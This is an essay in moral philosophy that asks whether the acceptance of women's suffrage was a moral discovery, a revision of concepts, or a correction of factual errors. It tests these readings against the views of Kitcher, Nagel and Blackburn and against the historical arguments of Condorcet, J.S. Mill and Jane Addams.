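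Even if the meeting accepts the complaint, it still has to choose a remedy. Parliament could let wives keep their wages without giving them the vote. Supporters of the vote will answer that a parliament elected only by men can take those rights away again, or neglect the next problem. Opponents may worry that politics will cause quarrels within families. Nobody can settle this by argument alone, but Kitcher allows groups to test a proposal by living under it, so other countries could learn from what happened in New Zealand after women gained the vote there in 1893.

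Kitcher's method comes close to assuming its conclusion, because women take part as equals in a discussion of whether they should have an equal part in politics. But a place in the discussion is not quite the same as a vote, since Kitcher wants to include everyone a decision affects, even future generations, who cannot vote. So someone still has to show that women need the vote to protect their interests.

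Women who opposed women's suffrage are a harder case. If Kitcher attributes their opinion to false consciousness, his theory becomes as hard to refute as that of a realist who blames the women's upbringing. His ideal conversation partly protects him from this problem, because it depends on what these women would say if they were better informed. Lane thinks good information would correct several of the false beliefs involved, such as that male rule is inevitable or that whatever serves men's interests serves everyone's. If some women still opposed suffrage after that, Kitcher would have to take their objection seriously.

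### Redesigning the concept of a citizen

Kitcher is mainly interested in changing moral practices, while philosophers who work on conceptual engineering ask how people should change the concepts themselves. Sally Haslanger, in *Gender and Race* (2000), proposed that we ask what we want a concept of "woman" for and choose the definition that best serves that purpose. Her own purpose was to fight injustice, so she defined a woman, roughly, as someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. Few people mean this by the word, but Haslanger argues that such a concept helps us to recognise and oppose a real pattern of mistreatment. If the mistreatment ended, there would be no women in this sense, which is the result she hopes for.

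We can ask the same question about "citizen". If the word's purpose is to pick out who may speak for a household, it makes sense to apply it to one member of each, much as Diderot did. If its purpose is to pick out people who live under the laws and should therefore help choose the lawmakers, leaving out women defeats that purpose. Children and resident foreigners live under the laws too, so anyone who adopts this second purpose needs further reasons to exclude them.

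Matthieu Queloz gives a general account of such choices in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025). He argues that we have reason to use a concept when we need it, and that our needs depend on our concerns, abilities and circumstances. When any of these changes, a concept may no longer meet our needs. The idea of a citizen as the head of a household may suit a society in which families own property and work as units, but it is less suitable when many women earn wages and deal with officials themselves.

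But we also have to ask whose needs count. The old concept served male householders quite well and left them to decide whether to replace it.

Another worry is that a new definition just changes the subject. Diderot wrote that women were not really citizens, and a modern feminist who calls them citizens is using the word in a different sense. Both could be right, but then it is unclear what they disagree about. Defenders of revision usually reply that the two sides share a topic because they use the word for the same purpose, here to settle who has political standing. Haslanger has suggested in other work that a better definition may show what we were talking about all along, which brings conceptual engineering much closer to discovery.

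Improving a moral concept may also not be enough for moral progress. In *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell suggest that it is progress in knowledge, but is moral progress only if people then follow moral norms better or become better motivated or more virtuous. By this test, a country that called women citizens but still kept them from voting would have made little moral progress.

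### Improvement or mere change

People can also revise their concepts for the worse. When the deputies who wrote the French constitution of 1791 made every woman a "passive" citizen, they presumably thought they were meeting a need. Pragmatists have to explain why this was a step backwards and why women's suffrage was an improvement, without saying that women had a claim to equality all along.

Rorty does little to meet this demand. Following Dewey, he says that people once counted men's domination of women as a good and now reject it for the sake of a greater good that feminism has allowed them to imagine. He denies that it is evil in itself. On his view, calling the new good greater is like calling mammals preferable to reptiles. We say it from our own point of view, and nothing beyond that makes it true. Rorty even lists the Nazis, alongside the early Christians, among the groups that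 tried to bring about new possibilities through new ways of speaking.

Sabina Lovibond, one of the philosophers Rorty criticised in the lecture, replied in an essay also called *Feminism and Pragmatism*. She points out that Rorty thinks pragmatism is as useful to Mussolini as to Dewey, so nothing in it favours feminism. She argues that people who joined the feminist movement historically thought they were responding to a moral claim from outside themselves. Even an oppressed woman can choose between standing by other women and looking after herself, and she may stand by them out of conscience.

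Rorty grants that it was always true that women should not have been oppressed, so it isn't obvious what he wants feminists to give up. According to Lovibond, he lets them call their claims "true" to express agreement, but not to say that the claims would survive all criticism if inquiry went as far as it usefully could. A campaigner who can't say this has lost an important hope, that she could persuade her opponents through discussion rather than force or manipulation.

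This is a good objection to Rorty's advice, and he partly concedes it when he says that practical politics will often require feminists to talk like universalists. It is a weaker argument for moral facts, because campaigners may have been wrong about what they were responding to, and a claim might survive all criticism without any stance-independent fact making it true. Kitcher defines moral truth as something similar to this kind of survival, so a pragmatist can accept much of what Lovibond says by following Kitcher instead of Rorty.

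Kitcher then has to explain what makes the later judgements better than the earlier ones. Rottschaefer argues that he can't do this without appealing to moral properties that already existed. Kitcher's account of progress relies on basic needs, such as food and safety from violence, and not merely on satisfying people's desires. People had these needs before they had any moral rules, and whether a rule meets them doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it does. Rottschaefer holds that these needs are already morally significant and that sympathy is one way we detect them.

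Rottschaefer supports this with research on how children learn moral rules. Parents who point out the harm a child has done are more successful than parents who rely on threats or withdraw their affection. He concludes that the harm itself helps to produce the child's moral belief, which is the kind of link that Kitcher couldn't find in Woolman's case. But the research shows that pointing out harm helps children to adopt their parents' rules, and those rules may be bad. A father in 1850 could truthfully have told his daughter that she upset her family by speaking at public meetings, and she might have learned the rule against it.

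Kitcher can agree that needs and harms are facts, which puts him close to Railton. They both still have to explain why everyone's needs count equally. Kitcher answers that the original function of ethics was to look after every member of the band. In *The open-ended normativity of the ethical*, Buchanan (2012) objects that Kitcher describes this function in two ways, sometimes as remedying altruism failures because they harm society and sometimes as just remedying them.

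The difference matters for women's suffrage. Excluding women from politics caused little disorder in Fox's Britain, so on the first description there was hardly anything to correct. On the second, men who ignored women's wishes were already failing morally. Kitcher would then have to explain why this was a failure even when the men lost nothing by it.

Lane raises a similar difficulty about the ideal conversation. Kitcher says that a society should review its restrictions on groups such as women from time to time, even if nobody complains. Lane doesn't see how Kitcher can justify this if a change counts as progress only because the right procedure produced it, just as the result of a fair lottery is fair whoever wins. A belief's bad history doesn't show that it would fail in a better discussion. And if there is no moral reality apart from the procedure, people can't be mistaken about morality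 before the procedure has started.

Lane suggests accepting that people have no duty to make progress where nobody sees a problem. In the imagined world where everyone is content with women's exclusion, no one would be to blame for leaving things as they are. Even if better-informed women would have objected, someone in that world would still need a reason to ask whether they would. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to prefer the discovery reading. The imagined case has less bearing on real campaigns for the vote, where some women did complain, and Lane agrees that ignoring them was a fault in the procedure.

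Lane still thinks the approach has promise. People create some facts by acting together, such as the fact that a piece of paper is money, and he suggests that moral facts might arise in a similar way. Women's claim to equality could then be a fact now without having been one in 1797, but this would make it harder to say what Fox got wrong.

Kitcher's conversation requires equality and sympathy from the start, so critics may suspect that it yields liberal conclusions only because he built liberal values into it. Fuerstein makes a similar charge against the German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who defines progress as a process of learning from experience. He observes that when we say people learned something about women's rights in the twentieth century, we do so because we already believe that women were morally entitled to those rights. Opponents could equally claim to have learned from experience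 that the old roles were better. They could even admit that those roles are not natural and still prefer to live by them.

Dewey's approach also relies on liberal values, but Fuerstein thinks it does so openly. Deweyans give equal weight to everyone's frustrations and take seriously what people think of their own lives. They can then call women's exclusion regressive because it ignores frustrations that women would express in a free and equal discussion. This means ranking societies, and Western ones will tend to come out ahead, which is uncomfortable. Fuerstein notes that only four of the top twenty countries on the United Nations gender inequality index are outside the West. He calls this "weak hegemony" and suspects that any idea of progress involves some of it.

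Kitcher thinks he can defend his values, not just declare them, by arguing that a moral outlook has to be coherent, so that its ideal of a good life fits with its method for settling disagreements. An outlook that ignored the wishes of large groups would need a rule for deciding whom to ignore, and he thinks such a rule is very hard to find. But the history of the franchise suggests otherwise, since many societies used sex as a simple rule for centuries without falling apart. The rule would have been much harder to defend in a discussion where women had an equal voice, but men who believed in it had no reason to agree to such a discussion.

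## Views between the two, and what each predicts

There are other views besides discovery and revision. A philosopher can hold that moral truths are objective but that some are recent. Another view is that people came to understand an old concept better without replacing it. Someone who denies that there are stance-independent moral facts may still want to say that excluding women from voting was always wrong. The change may also have involved no new moral thinking, if people just stopped believing false things about women.

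### Truths with a date

Nagel (2023), in *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, defends a kind of moral realism. He holds that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone believes, but that some claims that are true now were not true in the past. He thinks morality contains many norms and values, some of which people can understand only after passing through earlier stages of thought and earlier institutions. He doesn't think progress is the ever wider use of one timeless principle, such as impartial benevolence.

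Nagel's argument starts by contrasting morality with chemistry. Salt was sodium chloride long before anyone could have known it, but moral truths are about reasons for acting, and a reason is always a reason for somebody. Ladwig (2025), in *Die wandelbare Wahrheit der Moral*, reports Nagel's example of severe pain in the age of the dinosaurs. The pain was already bad, but there was no reason to relieve it, because no creature alive could act on reasons. Few realists would object to this. Nagel then adds a stronger condition, that people have a reason only if they can recognise it in their own time. If they could recognise it only after centuries of further history, they don't have it yet.

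Some reasons meet this condition everywhere, since anyone with ordinary sympathy can see that causing agony counts against an action. Nagel's main example of a reason that met it only later is the liberal principle of political legitimacy. Roughly, a state's principles for governing its citizens must be acceptable to them as free and equal people, so they have a right to criticise their rulers and vote them out. Nagel thinks that even Thomas More in the sixteenth century and Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth could not have grasped this principle, and that it was therefore not yet true in their day.

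This differs from ordinary relativism because people can fail to see a reason that is within their reach. Cottingham, in *Thomas Nagel, Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, quotes Nagel's warning that we may be "too pig-headed, dishonest, or self-deceiving" to recognise some truths that already apply to us. Cottingham is less happy with Nagel's claim that basic moral truths are just true in themselves and that nothing makes them true, because he thinks it ends the explanation too soon. This claim also sets Nagel apart from realists who say that moral facts make moral judgements true.

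Ladwig thinks Nagel should have been a more consistent realist. The sentence "Bernd Ladwig is a professor in Berlin in 2025" is about a person and a job that have not always existed, but its truth doesn't change over time. In the same way, a principle about elections can apply only where there are states and still be timelessly true. He also argues that nobody could ever prove the religious doctrines used to justify persecuting heretics, so the reasons for persecution were bad from the start. He would keep Nagel's condition as a test of when we may blame people.

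Nagel considers this alternative in a footnote and rejects it because he thinks whether something was unjust depends on reasons for action that people in earlier times didn't have. Ladwig answers that "having a reason" is ambiguous. Long before anyone knew about germs, doctors had a reason to wash their hands in the sense that doing so would have saved lives, but in another sense they had no reason to, because they couldn't have known this. Nagel needs the second sense, and it isn't clear why morality should use only that one.

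Setiya (2023), in *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, asks what is at stake here, since we could just as well say that the truth was there all along and that we can't blame people who lacked the concepts to see it. Both descriptions lead to the same verdict on More, and both imply that hardly anyone would have defended free expression before the necessary ideas existed, so we can't use historical evidence to choose between them. But if Ladwig is right, we may now be breaking moral requirements that nobody alive could discover, while on Nagel's view there are no such requirements.

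Nagel's view agrees with the discovery reading about the whole period in which people campaigned for women's suffrage and differs only about earlier centuries. Nagel's test is whether people could grasp the reasons for a moral claim at the time. Condorcet had grasped the reasons for women's suffrage by 1790 and had published them in ordinary political French, so by this test women's claim to the vote was true by then. Fox could have grasped them too. Women's suffrage may look at first like one of Nagel's late truths, because the principle of legitimacy includes a right to vote and Setiya mentions feminism as a development that, on Nagel's view, brought new concepts and so changed what is morally true.

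It is hard to apply even there. Cottingham reports that Nagel thinks slavery was wrong all along, because he can hardly believe the ancient Greeks had no sense that there was something sickening about it. One could say something similar about women's subordination. Athenian men voted on laws in person, and around 391 BC Aristophanes staged a comedy in which Athenian women disguise themselves as men and vote to put women in charge. The audience could imagine women voting, but that doesn't show they could see a reason for it, since they were imagining it as a joke. O'Grady, in *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, & Moral Progress and Analytic Philosophy & Human Life*, asks how Nagel distinguishes reasons that people overlooked from reasons they could not have had. Without an independent way to tell, we are likely to call a reason accessible whenever we already think people should have seen it.

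### A better grasp of old concepts

Nagel allows that progress sometimes requires new concepts. Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, argues instead that moral progress in belief deepens our grasp of concepts we already have, as we see more fully what they involve and how widely they apply. In her view, progress in practice puts this better understanding into behaviour and institutions. For example, someone who knows what a promise is may come to understand the same concept better by seeing that he can make a promise just by nodding.

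On Moody-Adams's view, people in 1790 already had the concepts of justice and equality, and later understood that these ruled out denying women the vote. This resembles the discovery reading because people could be wrong about what their own concepts required. But what they found out might be about equality as they themselves understood it, and need not be a stance-independent fact. The view also resembles the revision reading because people's understanding of a concept changed. On the revision reading, though, they gave the concept a new rule, while Moody-Adams would say they learned to follow the old one properly.

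Whether women's suffrage revised a concept or applied an existing one may depend on the word. If Diderot was right about how people used *citoyen*, then calling women citizens in the full sense changed the rule for using that word. But Condorcet's opponents had already declared that rights were universal, so when he called women "equal" he could accuse them of failing to apply what they said. People may therefore have revised their concept of a citizen because they had come to understand equality better.

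Deepening an old concept can't account for all moral progress. American feminists in the 1970s popularised the term "sexual harassment" for behaviour that many women had experienced but that had no settled name. They could explain the new concept in familiar terms, but it was not just a better understanding of one that people already had. Women's suffrage is an easier case for Moody-Adams, since the first people to demand it used political words that everyone knew. New classifications can also do great harm. Zhou (2023), in *Conceptual Improvements*, points out that the Nazis' portrayal of Jews as disease-carrying rats helped to bring about the Holocaust. So anyone who explains progress by changes in concepts also has to say which changes are improvements.

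Moody-Adams thinks that better beliefs normally come first and better practices follow, though she accepts that the order can be reversed. The philosopher Julia Hermann questions this in *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, published on Justice Everywhere. She argues that people work out what justice means partly by drafting laws, trying out policies and running into new injustices. Some of the changes they learn from were made for other reasons, such as self-interest. If she is right, a country might give women the vote for reasons that had little to do with justice, and its people might later come to see that doing so was just.

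### Saying that it was always wrong

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks someone who doesn't believe in stance-independent moral facts can still say that women's exclusion was wrong even when everyone accepted it. He starts from expressivism, the theory that moral statements express attitudes and do not describe anything. In the theory's crudest form, "stealing is wrong" means something like "boo to stealing".

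This crude version has a well-known problem with moral claims inside "if" clauses. In *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, an interview with Dall'Agnol (2002), Blackburn gives the example that if kindness to one's mother is good, then so is kindness to one's father. We understand this claim, but "if hurray to be kind to your mother" is nonsense. Peter Geach used such examples in 1965 to argue that expressivists could not account for the way we reason about morality. John Mackie later argued that ordinary moral talk is meaningful but mistaken, because it presupposes moral facts and there are none.

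Blackburn's programme, quasi-realism, tries to explain why people who are expressing attitudes speak as if they were describing a moral reality, and why they are right to do so. He uses a modest theory of truth, on which "it is true that stealing is wrong" adds nothing to "stealing is wrong", so anyone entitled to say the second is entitled to say the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*, a view of this kind may even allow people to say that stealing would still be wrong whatever anyone thought of it.

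Blackburn also applies the word "know" to some moral views. He says he knows that people shouldn't be unkind to children, because he can't imagine a good argument that would change his mind. He firmly believes that there should be a minimum wage, but he doesn't claim to know this, because an economist might persuade him that a minimum wage does harm. By this standard, most people today would probably say they know that women should have the vote.

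A quasi-realist can therefore say that women's exclusion was wrong in 1797, that it would have been wrong even if every woman had approved of it, and that Fox was mistaken. When she says this, she expresses her own opposition to excluding women, even in imagined cases where everyone, including her, favours it. A realist can use the same words to report a fact.

As Lovibond notes, Rorty wrote that it was "true in earlier times that women should not have been oppressed", and he compared this with the truth of Newton's theory of gravity before Newton stated it. He said in a footnote that "slavery is absolutely wrong" has always been true, even at times when it would have sounded crazy to everyone. For Rorty, calling a claim true only expresses agreement with it, and he can agree with a claim about the eighteenth century as easily as with one about today. These remarks therefore don't commit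 him to the discovery reading, though they seem to state it when read alone.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares quasi-realism with fictionalism, whose followers are willing to use sentences of a certain kind without believing them. Like a quasi-realist, a fictionalist about morality could say that women always had a right to vote without being a realist. When a campaigner in 1910 or a survey respondent today makes this claim, we learn that they condemn the past, but not which theory of morality is correct.

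Realists and quasi-realists still disagree about why we talk this way. Blackburn says the word "red" corresponds to something in the world, while the basic function of moral words is to put pressure on plans and conduct. Realists who think moral facts affect us will say these facts help explain why people came to condemn the exclusion of women. If this is right, the causes of the change matter more than how people talked about it.

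### Mistakes about women

On the factual-correction reading, people kept their moral principles and dropped false non-moral beliefs, such as the belief that women were incapable of political judgement.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, explain how such a mistake can last. Where women receive only a basic education and do only menial work, they have little chance to show what they could do. Everyday experience then seems to confirm that they are less rational, which could mislead even a fair-minded observer, and people use this belief to justify the restrictions that produced the experience. Buchanan and Powell infer that a society may need to reduce an injustice somewhat before its members can see clearly that it is one. If so, we would expect better schooling for women to have come before the vote and to have changed what people believed about women.

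The reading is attractive because it needs no special theory of morality. Realists and pragmatists both accept that people can be wrong about women's abilities. It leaves open what makes the shared principles correct, so it can be combined with either of the main readings. For example, someone may hold that the principle was a moral fact known since antiquity and that ignorance about women was the only obstacle.

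But some opponents may not have been mistaken about the facts they cited. Fox said that women depended on men and would vote as men wished. Many women in the 1790s were dependent, partly because the law made them so. If women were more independent a century later, Fox's principle would support a different conclusion because the facts had changed, without anyone having corrected an error. The covered-interests argument is even harder to classify because it raises both a factual question, whether husbands look after their wives' interests when they vote, and a moral one, whether that would be good enough if they did.

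People can also fail morally without making any factual mistake. Buchanan and Powell retell Alexis de Tocqueville's story of an aristocratic Frenchwoman who wrote to her daughter, before the Revolution, about a tax protest. The authorities had broken its leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, and she approved, calling it a fine example to the rest. She knew what had happened to her neighbours. Buchanan and Powell think that extreme inequality had made her unable to feel for them, though she was a caring grandmother. Better information about peasants would probably not have helped much, and some men's indifference to women's complaints may have been similar.

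We can test the factual-correction reading by looking at what opponents did when one of their factual claims failed. A man who opposed votes for women only because he thought women were uneducated should have changed his mind once he met enough educated women. If he instead moved on to another reason, such as that votes for women would cause quarrels at home, and then to a third, his beliefs about education were probably never the basis of his view.

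### Six predictions

The table shows the somewhat different things we would expect to find in the historical record if discovery, revision or factual correction were the main explanation for the change.

| Matter | Discovery | Revision | Factual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How campaigners argued | From principles, asking for what was already women's due | From needs and grievances that existing arrangements did not meet | From evidence of what women can do, under principles their opponents shared |
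| Disputed words | People misapplied words such as "equal", which covered women all along | The old usage left women out, and people gave the words a new rule | The rule stayed the same, and women turned out to satisfy it |
| Separate societies | They tend to agree, even with little contact and different needs | They agree where their problems are alike | They agree once they have similar evidence about women |
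| Causes of reform | Moral reasoning, or the harm that the injustice did | New needs, and people newly able to press them | Schooling, paid work and other things that made women's abilities visible |
| Whether the claim depends on the vote's effects | No on the rationalist version, but yes on the naturalist one | Yes, since the vote must help to solve a problem | Only where people objected to the vote because of its expected effects |
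| Whether the change can be undone | Yes, but undoing it would be a mistake | Yes, and perhaps rightly if needs changed | Yes, if the old beliefs about women returned |

The way campaigners argued is only weak evidence for either reading, because people choose arguments that will move their audience. A woman who thought of the vote as a useful new arrangement might still have appealed to ancient rights if members of parliament respected them. Rorty himself expected feminists to go on talking like realists in practical politics. Arguments from principle therefore fit the discovery reading only slightly better than the revision reading.

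We have to separate legal words from moral ones. A defender of discovery can admit that "citizen" in an old statute covered only men, as long as women had a moral claim that the statute ignored. Judges who decide that a legal term includes women may be interpreting the legislature's intentions or adapting an old text to new conditions. Evidence about moral words such as "just" and "equal" is more relevant but harder to find, since dictionaries and statutes seldom record the rule people follow in using them.

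Agreement between societies can be evidence for discovery, because independent observers who reach the same result have often found something real. Societies can also agree because they faced similar problems, which is how we explain why people in several parts of the world took up farming independently. Societies in which women earn wages and pay taxes may likewise arrive at women's suffrage because it solves a similar problem in each. Countries also copy their neighbours, and when they do, their agreement isn't independent. The most useful cases would be societies that had little contact with one another and lived in very different ways.

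The causes of reform matter most to the naturalist version of discovery. If the harm women suffered led them to complain, and their complaints changed people's minds, then the facts that Railton and Luco identify with injustice helped cause people to believe that women were treated unjustly. A pragmatist can give nearly the same explanation in terms of unmet needs. A debunking explanation, in which the truth of a moral belief plays no part in why people hold it, would count against the naturalist. Rationalists don't claim that moral facts cause anything, but their view does require people to have reasoned well, and Rehren and Blunden think we don't know how often that happens.

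The question about effects is partly about people's reasons. Someone who would support women's suffrage even if women's votes had never changed a law can't be relying on what the vote achieves in legislation. This fits the rationalist version of discovery, but a pragmatist may answer that being refused a say is itself a grievance, which the vote removes whatever parliament does afterwards. To separate the two views, we would have to ask people about a vote that brought women neither better laws nor greater standing, and few have considered such a case.

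All three readings predict that women's suffrage will usually last, because once women can vote, politicians who want to take the vote away have to face them at an election. Its survival therefore doesn't help us choose between the readings. Nor would its abolition by force, because people can suppress a truth as easily as a useful practice. A better test would be whether free, well-informed women ever decided to give up the vote because their lives had changed. A realist, at least of the rationalist kind, would have to call this a mistake, while a pragmatist might accept it as a reasonable new arrangement.

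The intermediate positions add few predictions of their own. Nagel's view makes the same predictions as the discovery reading for the period from 1790 onwards. Like the revision reading, it also predicts few demands for women's votes before people had the idea of government by consent. Moody-Adams's view gives us reason to look for people who accepted a principle of equality before they saw that it covered women. Quasi-realism predicts no difference in how people argue, because Blackburn designed it to make sense of moral talk as it is.

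### How much a shared prediction proves

When two theories both lead us to expect an outcome, seeing it happen gives us little reason to prefer either. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how little. For two rival theories it takes this form:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the outcome on the first theory ÷ its probability on the second)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose we think discovery and revision equally likely and set every other view aside. Suppose also that most separate societies come to accept women's suffrage, and that this outcome has a probability of 0.9 on the discovery reading and 0.7 on the revision reading. The odds are then 9 to 7 in favour of discovery, so its probability rises from 50% to 9/16, or about 56%.

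People who started with different opinions will still disagree. Someone who gave discovery only a 10% chance starts with odds of 1 to 9. The same evidence moves her to 1 to 7, or 12.5%.

For a realist who cites worldwide agreement as support, a lack of agreement would have weakened the case more than agreement strengthens it. On the same numbers, the probability that most societies do not agree is 0.1 on the discovery reading and 0.3 on the revision reading. The odds would then be 1 to 3, and the probability of discovery would fall from 50% to 25%.

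Several weak pieces of evidence can together be strong if they are independent. Suppose six independent outcomes each had a probability of 0.9 if suffrage was a discovery and 0.7 if it was a revision. Observing all six would multiply the odds of discovery by 9/7 six times, raising its probability from 50% to about 82%. But the evidence about women's suffrage is rarely independent. Campaigners, judges and voters in the same country read the same newspapers and learned the same political language, so if they all spoke of rights that women already had, we may have little more than one piece of evidence.

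A defender of either reading who picks the probabilities after seeing the outcome can make almost any outcome support it. An outcome with a probability of 0.9 on one reading and 0.1 on the other would move even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, in favour of the first. But the two readings disagree much less sharply than that about most of the six matters.

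## The arguments made for and against the vote

Campaigners for women's suffrage made all the kinds of argument we would expect on the discovery, revision and factual-correction readings. Some accused supporters of equal rights of breaking their own principle, others attacked common beliefs about women's nature, and others pointed to needs created by modern city life. Opponents gave equally varied reasons, and some still opposed the vote after conceding facts that seemed to support it.

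### Condorcet and consistency

Condorcet, in *The first essay on the political rights of women*, as Alice Vickery titled her 1893 translation of his article, did more than state a principle about who has rights. He also went through the common reasons for excluding women and replied that each would exclude many men as well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who believe in equal rights must not exclude women for a reason that they refuse to apply to men.
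2. Every reason for excluding women applies to many men too.
3. People who believe in equal rights refuse to exclude those men.
4. Therefore they must not exclude women.

Most of Condorcet's article supports the second premise. He granted that pregnancy might sometimes keep women from public business, but nobody had proposed to disenfranchise men who suffered from gout or bronchitis. To the objection that women had shown no genius, he replied that most men had not either. Even if a few highly educated men surpassed every woman, the rest did not, and it would be absurd to limit citizenship to those few. He partly accepted the charge that women followed their feelings and lacked a sense of justice, but he blamed their education and their exclusion from public affairs. He added that the same reasoning would take rights away from labourers with no time to study, and would eventually leave only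 people with a full legal education as citizens.

Condorcet's argument applies a principle his opponents already accepted. He did correct some factual beliefs, for example by asking whether Elizabeth I's failings had done more harm than those of her father, Henry VIII. But he was willing to grant for the sake of argument that men had better minds, and he still thought women should have political rights. So the factual-correction reading doesn't describe his thinking well.

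An opponent could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the third premise, as the deputies who wrote the constitution of 1791 did when they excluded many men as well. Condorcet could then show only that women who met the same conditions as voting men should vote too. He made this narrower argument himself. Some noblemen owed their seats in the assembly to women landowners, who could take part in elections through a proxy. If voting by proxy was absurd, he asked, why not let these women vote in person?

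Campaigners for equal rights also need a reason to exclude children that doesn't apply to women. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace had said that all the human inhabitants of a country should have equal rights before the law. An opponent replied in a letter to The Times (1909) that the young are human too, and that women already had equal civil rights. Vickery, a doctor and suffrage campaigner, had answered the point about children in her remarks on Condorcet. She argued that children gain their rights as they grow up, so anyone who excludes women for good must think of them as permanent children or as failures.

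Other campaigners used famous political texts against the people who admired them. The Online Library of Liberty's *The Best of the OLL No. 50* explains that the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 did not mention women, and that Olympe de Gouges tried to put this right in 1791 with a Declaration of the Rights of Woman. She followed the original article by article and wrote women into it. The convention at Seneca Falls in 1848 did much the same with the American Declaration of Independence, declaring that all men and women are created equal.

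It is hard to say whether adding "and women" applied the old principle or changed it. If "men" in the original meant human beings, the new wording only clarified the principle. If it meant males, the convention replaced the principle with a new one. In *Enfranchisement of Women* (1851), Harriet Taylor Mill considered the principle old. She wrote that the demand was new as a subject for public meetings, but not to anyone who felt the principles of popular government as well as acknowledging them. Moody-Adams's account of moral progress would lead us to look for people who acknowledge a principle without feeling its force.

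### Mill and women's nature

John Stuart Mill, who as a member of parliament had tried in 1867 to replace "man" with "person" in a bill on the franchise, argued mainly from ignorance. Mill, in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), denied that anyone knew what women were naturally fit for:

1. A difference between the sexes counts as natural only if upbringing and circumstances can't explain it.
2. People have observed women only in societies where men had power over them.
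3. Nobody understands well enough how such conditions shape character to allow for their effects.
4. So nobody knows what women are naturally unable to do.
5. Anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom must prove that the restriction is needed.
6. Therefore claims about women's nature can't justify restricting women's freedom.

Mill compared women's character to a tree that men keep half in steam and half in snow, while supposing that it grows that way by itself. He thought most men based their opinions of women on their own wives, and that a wife has good reasons to hide her thoughts from someone with authority over her. He also thought people call things unnatural when they are merely unused to them. As an example, he said that people in distant countries could hardly believe England had a queen, while the English were used to having one but thought it unnatural for a woman to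 sit in parliament.

The argument corrects a factual belief in an unusual way, because Mill did not offer proof that women were capable. He thought nobody yet had good evidence either way, so he needed the fifth premise, a moral principle, to conclude that women should be free. He said people already accepted this principle in other matters. They expect an accuser to prove a murder, and they don't pass a law that only strong men may be blacksmiths.

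Mill seems to claim too much when he says that no other subject group has had its character so badly distorted. If nobody knows what women would be like in freedom, nobody can know how much their character has been distorted. His conclusion requires only the weaker claim that the distortion may be large.

The comparison with blacksmiths also doesn't fit voting well. The law can leave a weak blacksmith alone because he loses his customers, but a bad voter loses nothing, and everyone has to live under the laws he helps create. Later in the book, Mill argued separately that people need a vote to protect themselves from those who govern them, whether or not they could govern well.

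Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who helped organise the Seneca Falls convention, relied less on claims about what women are like. In "Solitude of Self", an 1892 speech to a congressional committee, she argued that each person has to face the hardest parts of life alone and so needs the education and rights to look after herself. In her view, a woman is an individual before she is a wife or mother. Stanton was applying an American belief in self-reliance, but anyone who thought of the household as the unit of politics would have had to change his idea of a citizen to agree with her.

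### Addams and the needs of city life

Jane Addams lived among poor immigrants at Hull-House in Chicago, a centre where reformers worked with their neighbours. Addams (1910), in *Why Women Should Vote*, an article for the *Ladies' Home Journal*, began by agreeing that women would always have duties at home. She then argued that they could no longer carry out these duties without the vote:

1. Women have a duty to keep their homes healthy and look after their children.
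2. In a modern city they can't do this without clean streets, safe milk, sound housing and good schools.
3. Whether they get these things depends on public officials, who answer to voters.
4. Women can't get the same results by influencing how men vote.
5. Therefore women need the vote to do their duty.

Addams took her evidence from Chicago. In the country a woman could sweep her own yard and feed the scraps to her hens, but in a tenement her children might die of diseases caused by uncollected rubbish. One spring scarlet fever spread through the city just when the schools had lost their nurses, because businessmen thought them too expensive. An Italian girl told her mother that babies had been healthier in Italy because the milk was clean, and that City Hall wanted to make Chicago's milk safe too but did not yet have quite enough votes.

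Addams supported the fourth premise with the story of a wealthy friend who had four sons and twelve grandsons of voting age. In the 1896 presidential election, the friend begged each of them to vote for William Jennings Bryan. They were devoted to her, but the most she could get was one grandson's promise not to vote.

This argument fits the revision reading best. Addams called the ballot an "implement", and the need for it was recent. Her conclusion could hold even if nobody had been wrong about women in 1790, since a farmer's wife then may have been able to keep her children healthy without a vote. Addams relied on an old belief about mothers' duties, but she asked her readers to change their idea of a citizen to include people who know about milk and drains as well as those who know about business and war. A year later, in a newspaper series also titled *Why Women Should Vote*, Addams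 (1911) attacked an old concept directly. She wrote that the ideal of a "lady" came from an age when all ladies lived in castles and was quite unsuited to industrial life.

Addams also reported that immigrant women who had never heard women's suffrage discussed saw a vote in city elections as a simple way to improve their daily lives. If so, they came to want the vote because of their needs rather than a theory. But Addams was campaigning when she reported this, and women who disagreed may not have come to Hull-House to tell her.

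Addams's argument gives no special claim to the vote to women without children, or to mothers whose husbands do half the housework. It also supports votes in city elections better than votes on foreign policy. She also made a different argument in *If Men Were Seeking the Franchise* (Addams, 1913), where she imagined a world in which women ruled and men had to petition them for the vote, inviting readers to judge both sexes by the same standard, as Condorcet had done.

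### Covered interests

James Mill, John Stuart's father, gave the best-known version of the covered-interests argument in his 1820 essay "Government". He wrote that people whose interests are plainly included in those of others "may be struck off without inconvenience" (reprinted by the Online Library of Liberty). He counted children in this group, and also women, because he held that the interests of almost all women were bound up with those of their fathers or husbands.

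He treated the vote as a device for making rulers serve the whole community, and argued that it would work just as well if women could not vote. He did not say that women were stupid or that they had no rights. A pragmatist could accept his general method, so seeing the vote as a useful tool doesn't by itself lead to support for women's suffrage.

The weak point in James Mill's argument is the factual claim about fathers and husbands. Elsewhere in the essay, he argued that people with unchecked power over others will use it for their own benefit, but he did not explain why this would be untrue at home. In Liberty Matters' *How James Might Have Been Improved Had John Stuart Mill Reviewed* (2014), present-day scholars of the essay call his failure to include women a mistake. His son, John Stuart Mill, pointed out that even badly beaten wives hardly ever dared to use the laws that protected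 them, because they would have to return to their husbands' power.

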